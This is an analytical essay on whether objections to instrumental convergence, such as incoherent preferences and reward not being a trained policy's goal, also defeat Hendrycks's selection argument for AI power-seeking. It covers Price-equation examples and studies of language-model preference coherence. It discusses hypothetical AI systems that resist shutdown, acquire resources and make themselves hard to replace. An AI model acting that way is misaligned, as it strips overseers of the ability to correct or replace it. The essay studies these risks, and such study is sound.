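# Objections to instrumental convergence and whether they also defeat selection arguments for AI power-seeking

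## What are the instrumental and selection arguments, and what does each assume?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The instrumental argument uses this thesis to predict that artificial intelligence (AI) systems with many different goals will seek power, because power helps to achieve nearly all of them. Power-seeking in this debate means behaviour that gains or keeps control over resources, options or people, whether or not the system represents power as a goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form. It remains one of the main reasons some researchers expect highly capable AI to escape human control.

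The selection argument leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. On this argument, systems and behaviours that secure their own continuation will become common, whether or not anything aims at that, because those that don't will disappear. Dan Hendrycks set out the argument at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

Critics have concentrated on the instrumental argument. They reply that real AI systems are not coherent maximizers, that training on a reward does not produce a system that pursues reward, and that a trained system's "values" may be a bundle of habits tied to particular situations. How far these objections also apply to the selection argument depends on its assumptions, which involve very little about how a system works inside and a good deal about the conditions under which systems are kept, copied or discarded.

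### From goals to power

Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference talk, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so being switched off scores very badly by its own measure, and a robot able to foresee this will act to prevent it. Extra resources would help it play more and better chess, so it will try to get those too, and it will try to copy itself onto other machines. Although nobody gave the robot a wish to live or to own things, both follow from the goal of playing chess, given enough ability to work out consequences.

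Omohundro supports the illustration with a longer argument. He counts a system as intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. A system with more than one goal, such as playing chess and playing checkers, has to weigh them against each other. Economists represent this weighing with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent is an expected-utility maximizer if its choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one consistent scale. On his reading, a theorem from the foundations of economics shows that any agent whose choices don't fit this description can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing in return, even by its own standards. Circular preferences are the simplest example. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to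 Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and never end up better off.

In markets and in nature, rivals exploit such irrationalities until they disappear, so selection already plays a supporting role in the instrumental argument. But rivals create pressure to fix only the flaws they currently exploit. Omohundro thought that an AI able to examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible flaw and end up close to an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent protects its utility function, since an agent that loves books would consider it a disaster to be changed into one that burns them. It also protects itself and acquires space, time, free energy and matter, which are useful for almost any goal.

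Bostrom stated the idea more carefully. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine might care only about counting grains of sand. Instrumental convergence offers a way to predict such a machine's behavior without knowing its final goal. He listed five intermediate aims that raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own cognition, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and no one would say they have a drive to do it. He also qualified the thesis, noting that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or turn them into something useful, or for one that faces rivals of similar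 strength.

Power plays little explicit part in either text. Later authors made it central, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows how most of the items on the older lists fit under it. A dead agent has no power to pursue anything, while resources, information and better cognition all add to what an agent can bring about. He adds that the argument leads to catastrophe only if it is hard to be confident, before deployment, that training has removed the default tendency, and if a system with superhuman abilities that values power is dangerous to humanity. His formal work partly supports the claim that power is useful for most goals, but one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

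### What the agent has to be like

Critics of this reasoning target its assumptions about the agent. One is that the agent has coherent preferences, which the argument supports with the theorem about exploitation. Bostrom himself had doubts about this step. A bookmaker can in principle drain an agent of money if its beliefs violate the rules of probability. But an agent that does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and may save itself effort. Tarsney builds expected-utility maximization into his model but calls it a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical that optimization will eliminate every other kind of agent. The instrumental argument in its usual form assumes coherence, which is much disputed.

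The instrumental argument also assumes that the system has a final goal. Omohundro included this in his definition of intelligence. One way Bostrom considered of predicting a machine's behaviour was to suppose that its designers can engineer its goal system so that it stably pursues the goal they set. Developers of present systems do not write in goals this way. They train a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, by adjusting the parameters of a network. In reinforcement learning, the adjustment depends on reward, a number that the training process uses to determine which behaviour to strengthen. Training a policy this way does not settle whether it ends up with a goal, or whether any such goal is related to reward. Yet Tarsney notes that the formal theorems on power-seeking assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards or has been trained to do so. The instrumental argument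 still applies if the system has the wrong goal, which is the case it is concerned with, but it does not apply to a system without a final goal.

Finally, the goal has to keep guiding behaviour when circumstances change. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi and which cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it finds itself in a situation where destroying the human species would yield more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This threat is real only if the same goal governs the machine's behaviour in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. Some critics think training instead produces contextual heuristics, or "shards", which are learned tendencies that influence action only in the kinds of situation that formed them. A chess robot with only such tendencies would look for strong moves when a board is in front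 of it, but might not react at all to a hand reaching for its power switch. Bostrom's case for self-preservation also assumes that the goal extends some way into the future.

### From populations to persistence

Hendrycks starts instead with the whole population of AI systems and the competition between the companies and militaries that use them. He observes that people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity, and says we may likewise be able to predict some traits of future AI without knowing how engineers will build it. His argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape the result. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

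To show that natural selection applies to machines, he uses three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), later individuals must tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from (retention), and different variants must spread at different rates (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes. In the selection argument, "fitness" means only how far a system or pattern is retained or copied, and implies nothing about quality or desire.

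Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet the conditions. They vary because armies, firms and private users adapt them to different needs. He also thinks that many gradually improving systems are more likely than a single AI that leaps ahead of the rest. Retention happens whenever someone copies a model, fine-tunes an old version into a new one, or trains one system to imitate another. Even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Systems differ in fitness because customers adopt some and drop others, and competitors imitate whatever sells.

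Whether selection favors power-seeking depends on which traits raise an AI's fitness. Being useful raises fitness, and so does merely appearing useful. Hendrycks compares two hypothetical AIs, one that is easy to switch off and another so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a serious nuisance. People are much more likely to get rid of the first, so the second is more likely to remain in use. Influence and resources can also raise fitness, because a system that has them may do better work for its owner or be able to pressure people to keep using it.

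These three conditions establish less than their role in the argument might suggest. Retention requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next, and Hendrycks lists musical genres, legal systems and car designs among the other things that qualify. Meeting the conditions shows only that some selection is going on, not how strong it is or what it favours, and he accepts that the risk becomes a question of degree. In his lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he ties the intensity of selection to the amount of competition and variation, both of which he expects to be high.

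The conditions do not even guarantee that the average trait in a population will change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) discusses an example from Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. In a small imagined population, the rich have more children than the poor and wealth runs strongly in families, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. All three conditions hold, yet average wealth stays the same. The AI counterpart would be a population in which systems that are hard to switch off spread faster, but each round of retraining makes the new versions a little easier to switch off.

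### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases the propagation of an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, and his definition makes no reference to motive. He gives examples from nature. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a grazing animal, makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where the grazer will eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the lioness ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes. In the same sense, an AI that takes over a task and leaves people without work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human being.

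This definition lets the argument avoid assumptions about AI psychology, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. If every machine that displaces a worker is selfish, a population of selfish machines may be a population of efficient ones, and the argument needs a further step to show that they would seize control. Hendrycks acknowledges this in an appendix, where he replaces "instrumental convergence" with "fitness convergence" and separates selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that hoards all resources for itself may do worse than one that spends them on offspring, and elephants become much smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. An agent may even sacrifice itself to save others that carry similar information. This last possibility is hard to reconcile with his statement in the main text that an AI which does not preserve itself is by definition less likely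 to propagate, because a model that allows a successor trained on its outputs to replace it may pass on more of its information than one that tries to keep running.

So the selection argument for power-seeking needs an empirical premise that the three conditions do not supply. The premise is that, given how people and institutions actually keep, copy and replace AI systems, behaviour that gains or holds control raises fitness by enough to outweigh whatever people do to select against it.

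### The Price equation

George Price, working in London, published an equation in 1970 that makes the role of each ingredient exact. It describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) explains the equation's two terms with a grocer's apples. Three apples have quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. If a shopper takes only the best one, the average in the basket is 0.9, and the whole rise of 0.4 is due to selection. If the shopper also handles all the apples roughly while choosing, and each loses 0.05 in quality, the basket averages 0.85. The rise is then 0.35, which is 0.4 from selection minus 0.05 from handling. The first term captures selection, and the second captures everything else that changes the trait between generations.

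For AI, take 100 systems, of which 20 have a trait that makes them hard to replace. Each of those 20 leaves on average 1.5 copies in the next generation, and each of the other 80 leaves 1. A system that simply stays in service counts as one copy of itself. The symbols then take these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| z | The trait value of one system | 1 if hard to replace, 0 if not |
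| z̄ | The average of z, here the share of systems with the trait | 0.20 |
| Δz̄ | The change in that average over one generation | 0.073 |
| w | Fitness: the number of copies a system leaves | 1.5 or 1 |
| w̄ | Average fitness | 1.1 |
| Cov(w, z) | Covariance, a measure of how far high w goes together with high z: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄ | 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 |
| Δz | The average trait value of a system's copies, minus its own | 0, because copies are faithful |
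| E(wΔz) | The average of w times Δz over all systems | 0 |

The first term is 0.08 divided by 1.1, or about 0.073, and the second is zero, so the share rises from 20% to 27.3%. Counting the copies gives the same answer. The 20 hard-to-replace systems leave 30 copies and the other 80 systems leave 80, and 30 out of 110 is 27.3%. Each further generation multiplies the ratio of hard-to-replace systems to the rest by 1.5. Their share passes 50% in the fourth generation and reaches about 94% after ten.

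These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With an advantage of 1.1 copies against 1, ten generations raise the share only to 39%. The second term also matters. If, with the original advantage, one in ten of the copies that should inherit the trait loses it, perhaps because engineers clean up the design, then 27 systems out of 110 have the trait after one generation, or 24.5%, and over time the share levels off at 70%. If a third or more of the copies lose it, the trait dies out despite its advantage.

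No term in the equation refers to a goal. The letter z is a measurable property, and w is a count. A system may be hard to replace because it schemes to make itself indispensable, or because a company built its billing around it and no longer knows how the connection works. If z and w have the same values in both cases, the equation gives the same result. Preferences, beliefs and plans can be among the causes of w, but the calculation doesn't require them. The objection that an AI has no coherent preferences, or no goal at all, therefore doesn't invalidate the calculation.

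The same generality limits what the equation can prove. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* describes it as a statistical identity whose terms have a causal meaning only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what. The 94% is a forecast only if there is independent reason to think that the advantage of 1.5 to 1 will persist for ten generations. A positive covariance also does not prove that the trait itself is being selected. Godfrey-Smith counts a change as natural selection on a trait only if differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction, and Hendrycks adopts this requirement in his more exact statement of the conditions. Without that causal link, a trait can still become more common by accident or by hitchhiking, which means occurring alongside another trait that is selected. Perhaps the most capable systems spread because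 they are capable, and also happen to be the most deeply embedded in their users' work. The share of hard-to-replace systems would then grow just as in the example, even though being hard to replace did not contribute to the growth.

If some individuals in a population die sooner than others and none reproduces, Godfrey-Smith counts this culling as a fragment of natural selection at most. In Price's broader framework, as Mann presents it, the shopper's apples undergo selection even though they have no offspring. The difference matters more for AI than for animals, because much of what happens to AI systems resembles the shopper's choice, as when a firm keeps one model running and retires another. The selection argument uses the broader sense, in which being kept counts as being selected.

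### Two levels of selection

"Population" can mean quite different things in this argument, and an objection often applies to only one of them. One such population is the set of patterns inside a single model, which training strengthens or weakens according to the behaviour they produce. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted so that whatever computation led to well-rewarded actions gains influence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a two-step procedure for working out which patterns gain. The first step is to identify the actions a pattern would lead to. A trash-grabbing pattern, for instance, makes the model reach for trash whenever some is in view. The second is to trace how far those actions cause the pattern to have influence in the deployed model. The more they do, the more strongly training selects the pattern.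 *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies Price's mathematics to both learning algorithms and natural selection. That mathematics fits networks less closely than it fits separate objects such as apples, because patterns in a network overlap and have no offspring that anyone could count.

Selection among systems occurs when some whole AI systems are kept, copied, imitated or used to build successors more than others. Customers, companies, governments and, increasingly, other software do the selecting. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an advantage because Windows users could not remove it, but it grew slow and incompatible with newer websites, and people left it for Google's Chrome. Microsoft has since shifted its focus to Edge, which now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome,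 so Chrome's design still spreads through its rival's product.

The two levels of selection, training and buyers' choices, can favor opposite traits. Training that rewards a coding model for passing tests may strengthen a habit of writing programs that do nothing except pass the tests, and buyers who notice the habit may abandon the model. Conversely, a hospital may keep using a model because its records are arranged around it, though training never rewarded that dependence. The Price equation connects the two levels. Applied to whole systems, it represents buyers' choices in the first term and the effect of retraining on a trait between versions as Δz in the second.

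An objection about what training leaves inside a model, such as the claim that trained policies do not optimize reward, bears directly on selection within training. It matters much less when a company compares two finished models by price and performance and keeps one. Domestication, or selection in which humans control which systems are reproduced, bears mainly on selection among systems, though developers also choose what training rewards.

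## Does the selection argument need coherent, utility-maximizing agents?

The usual instrumental argument assumes that agents have coherent preferences, on the grounds that others could exploit an incoherent agent. The selection argument does not need this assumption, but coherence is still relevant to it because some people expect selection itself to eliminate incoherent systems.

### Money pumps

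In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a pizza version of the circular trips between cities. A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom but pays a cent to switch to pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. The customer ends up with the original slice and one cent less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a seller could keep repeating it. The customer has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the first slice) would have turned out better in one respect and worse in none.

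An agent can also lose without trading in an obvious circle. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. No fixed exchange rate could explain all her trades. Yudkowsky argues from such cases that an agent that avoids every loss of this kind must behave as if it gave outcomes consistent values and weighted them by probabilities, as an expected-utility maximizer does. He attributes this conclusion to a large family of "coherence theorems".

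In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that there are no such theorems. The result that people usually have in mind, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
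- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will take a gamble between A and C over B when C is unlikely enough, and will take B when C is likely enough.

This theorem is not about losses. Showing that an agent must satisfy the axioms to avoid losses requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and those arguments rest on assumptions about how the agent trades. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

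### An agent with a gap in its ranking

Thornley's main case concerns completeness. Suppose an agent can have a Fabergé egg (A) or a long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither. The agent may be indifferent, or it may have a gap in its preferences. An indifferent agent would choose the egg if someone added a dollar to it, whereas an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Now let A-minus be the egg with a dollar less. An agent with a gap can prefer A to A-minus but have no preference between either of them and B. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant having equal utility, A and A-minus would both have the same utility as B, yet A has to have more than A-minus.

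Thornley proposes that such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, the agent may trade A for B, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then trade B for A-minus, which is worse than A. It would end up with A-minus when it could have kept A. With the rule, an agent that has given up A refuses A-minus and keeps B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

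Thornley argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that saw this choice coming would not have turned down X.

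The rule would also stop the pizza customer's money pump, but only by overriding a preference. After turning down mushroom, the customer cannot take onion, which ranks below it, and must keep the pineapple despite preferring onion. Thornley's guarantee assumes transitive preferences, so it does not cover this customer. Thornley's case shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without ranking all its options. This is enough to defeat the argument, since an agent with incomplete preferences is not an expected-utility maximizer. The most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness.

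### Replies to Thornley

The philosopher Adam Bales also criticizes the coherence argument, but he has doubts about this objection to it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he points out that Thornley asks whether an AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales asks only whether we can model its behaviour that way, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness works for that purpose. The example of the egg and the album shows why. An agent that swaps A for B and then refuses A-minus has made the same choices as an agent that ranked B highest all along.

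But this reply makes coherence easy to achieve and therefore uninformative. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another penny to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It seems to have circular preferences, but perhaps it just values bananas most at the first moment, carrots at the next and apples after that. If we can choose the utility function freely enough, any behaviour maximizes expected utility. To predict anything, we have to know roughly what the AI values, and the instrumental argument was supposed to work without our knowing much about that. Bales also notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, but this is not a guaranteed loss.

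*Let's look for coherence theorems*, another reply to Thornley, states the disputed claim precisely and tries to prove it, but finds a counterexample. A player can refuse to play or can name a whole number. Naming a number wins unless it matches a hidden one, in which case the player loses. Refusing is not a dominated strategy, because any number the player names might be the losing one. Yet no expected-utility maximizer would refuse, as long as the disutility of losing is finite. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so among infinitely many numbers, some have a small enough chance of losing that naming one is better than refusing. This supports Thornley even though the author grants transitivity. The author leaves open whether the claim holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

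In the discussion below that post, one reader complains that avoiding dominated strategies is too low a standard, since a player who refuses every bet that could go wrong passes up free money. Another describes a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds all later ones worse, refuses them following Thornley's rule, and ends up alone. If she doesn't rank being alone against the possible marriages, she has not followed a dominated strategy, but few would call the result a success. The same reader guesses that in rich environments, agents with reasonably simple preferences will have to come close to maximizing utility to do well, which may be right, though nobody in the discussion proves it.

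### Power without maximization

The instrumental argument can also work without coherence. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that a much weaker property is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. They use a version of Pac-Man simplified to three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power in the sense that staying alive keeps more outcomes within reach.

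Suppose death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives under the other four. For each order that puts death on top, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's changes the decision. The result depends on the effect of these swaps and has little to do with maximizing. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if, for every setting that makes it favour the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of the setting makes it favour the larger set. If there are *n* such rearrangements and they never lead to the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings make it favour the larger set as the smaller one.

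Many crude procedures meet this condition. One of them is the satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough:

| Procedure | How it picks an outcome | Average chance of survival across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | Picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 5 | 2/3 |
| Random chooser | Picks any of the three outcomes at random | 2/3 |
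| Number rule | Reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only on a 1 | 5/6 |
| Stubborn rule | Always picks death | 0 |

Only the stubborn rule fails, because no change of setting affects it. An incoherent agent may therefore still tend towards power, so Thornley's objection is not enough to defeat the instrumental argument.

The result has limits. The tendency holds across settings, but developers don't choose settings at random, so concluding that a particular system will probably seek power requires knowing which settings are likely in practice. Retargetability is also a property of the process that produces a policy, while power-seeking is a property of the policy itself. Finally, the procedures in the table choose among outcomes, which already takes some competence, since the ghost would soon catch a player who pressed buttons at random.

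### Incoherent systems can still spread

The selection argument needs even less than retargetability. It requires only that a trait helps the systems that have it stay in use or leave copies, and the first term of the Price equation measures this link. A purchasing system might prefer supplier X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and its owner might still keep it for years because no employee understands the company's order records. The cyclic preferences cost the owner a little money but don't reduce the dependence that keeps the system in use.

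Existing institutions show that this can happen under strong competition. Bales observes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member is consistent. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Democracies can cycle in a similar way as one government replaces another. Either the inconsistency does these bodies little harm, or majority voting brings benefits that outweigh the harm. Bales uses the examples to cast doubt on the idea that competition eliminates exploitable agents. The examples are also directly relevant to selection for power, since companies and states hold a great deal of it.

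Incoherence can still weaken selection. Suppose a system behaves so erratically that it does what keeps it in service only one time in five. If its advantage shrinks in proportion, the 1.5 copies against 1 in the earlier example become 1.1 against 1, so incoherence slows selection but doesn't block it.

### Could selection make AI coherent?

Some people argue that selection would itself produce coherent agents. If incoherent agents lose resources, competition should remove them, and the survivors should look like expected-utility maximizers. Selection would then supply the premise that the money-pump argument could not prove. Bales expects people to keep, deploy and improve the most capable systems, and he grants that exploitable preferences could make a system less capable. But he thinks immunity to exploitation has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems to.

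A preference that someone could exploit does no harm until someone exploits it, as in Bostrom's example of the bookmaker. The exploiter has to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it, and be able to make the necessary offers. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Most real-life exploitation relies on fraud, threats or better information, which consistent preferences don't prevent. Making an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into improving, say, its understanding of financial markets. Full consistency may take more computation than any system has, at least if the system distinguishes very many possible states of the world. An AI with circular preferences also may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with a consistent ranking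 has to drop one of these preferences, and might pay to replace C with A, which the original AI regards as a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that pressure against exploitation will at most push an AI towards behaving like a maximizer in the situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where people are likely to exploit it. The timing of exploitation is therefore crucial. Selection within training can remove a circular preference only if acting on it lowers reward during training, so the training tasks would have to include the trades that expose it. Selection among systems can remove it later, but only if the losses occur while the system is in use and before its owner decides whether to keep or copy it. The losses must also be large enough to matter next to differences in price and ability. If they begin only once the system is too entrenched to replace, this selection can no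 longer remove the preference.

Even well-timed losses need not produce a utility maximizer. If a company's purchasing system keeps buying back what it has just sold, the company can forbid it to do so. Thornley's rule would also stop some losses, as would refusing to trade with strangers. Selection removes the losing behaviour, and giving the system a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes is only one of many ways to do that.

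The instrumental argument needs an AI to be coherent when it gets an unusual opportunity to take control, and selection has had the least chance to act on behaviour in such situations. Selection pressure towards coherence may well be strong in some markets. AI traders that face each other every day could quickly expose each other's inconsistencies, and Bales mentions that an adversary with access to a system's code might find them even more easily. In those markets, selection would make AIs more like the agents the instrumental argument describes. But their coherence would be a result of selection, and the selection argument does not need it as a premise.

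### How coherent are current models?

Researchers have begun to measure the coherence of language models directly. In *Utility Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utility functions fitted larger models' choices better, and the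 team concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

The team also compared the utilities with scores for how much power each outcome would give an AI. The models' preferences moderately matched the scores for non-coercive power, with no trend as capability increased, while more capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power. Preferences also moderately matched a score for how far an outcome would spread AIs similar to the model. These results reflect stated preferences, whereas fitness in the selection argument depends on which systems people actually keep and copy. A model can therefore have high fitness without preferring outcomes that spread similar AIs.

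Later studies have tested the claim of coherence more strictly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took statements from the same set and built 100 "ladders" of seven steps, each step containing more of whatever made the original statement attractive. It compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model is coherent, the curve showing how often it chooses each step over a given unrelated statement should never dip as the steps rise. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of curves passed this test, ranging from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet when the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Larger models did not do consistently better. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%,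 54.1% and 41.3%, and reasoning raised all three. The test is strict, since a single small dip fails a whole curve. Most curves did rise overall, so the models seem to have real leanings but no exact ranking.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly gave seven open models pairs of items to compare. In moral dilemmas about a runaway car, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The models were also inconsistent about the populations of cities, where there is a right answer,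 so inconsistency is not confined to values. Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. When Wasson and Song (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, pooled a model's moral choices, they got a tidy ranking that matched none of its individual sets of choices. Results also vary with subject matter. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices between financial portfolios are highly transitive, but models often treat identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions change.

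A consistent ranking might also have no influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices of seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a winning entry would bring about either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the entry written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred entries from models that had simply been urged to do well 76.8% of the time. The instrumental argument needs preferences that drive action, so this result counts against reading the fitted utilities as goals. But the experiment measured only the quality of written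 work, and a preference could influence a choice between actions without making a model write better.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence in yet another sense. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of variance in the total:

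error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means that a model always goes wrong in the same way, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. The team infers that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

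Critics replied that this measure reveals little about goals. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it almost never makes a mistake and could pursue a harmful aim very effectively. One of the study's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, maintained that measured trends in errors are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. The critics are right about the definition, but the trend with longer reasoning still holds.

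This kind of variance matters less for the selection argument. If a model resists replacement in one run and cooperates in the next, selection can act only on how often it resists. But a company choosing between two models sees the results of thousands of runs, and one model can resist more often than the other even if both behave inconsistently from run to run.

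## Does it matter that trained policies do not optimize reward?

In one familiar version of the instrumental argument, developers train an AI to get as much reward as possible, the AI comes to want reward, and once it is capable enough, it takes control of whatever issues the reward and of anyone who might interfere. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that this confuses what training does with what the trained system wants. If he is right, the instrumental argument has one fewer candidate for an AI's final goal, but the selection argument is only slightly weakened, because its premises already include something close to Turner's account of reward.

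### What reward does in training

Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest version, each action leads to an update of this kind:

Δθ = η · A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The policy πθ, with parameters θ, gives each action *a* some probability in a situation *s*. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more probable. The step size is η, and the advantage A is how much more reward followed the action than usually follows in that situation. The action becomes more likely next time if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

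Reward enters the formula only through A, which scales a change to the policy. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent reward, predict it or prefer more of it. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The update strengthens the computation that produced the behaviour, which probably involved recognizing trash and moving an arm. Turner concludes that a reward function is best understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour, and that reading it as a utility function is a mistake.

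Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could satisfy it without explicitly representing reward. Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that primarily value their reward signal.

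One of Turner's arguments compares reward with an irrelevant feature of the training environment. If a robot is trained to put away trash in a blue room, few people would expect it to start thinking that putting away trash will make the walls blue, and then for training to strengthen that thought until the robot cares mainly about blue walls. Turner asked why anyone should expect this to happen with the thought that putting away trash will lead to reward.

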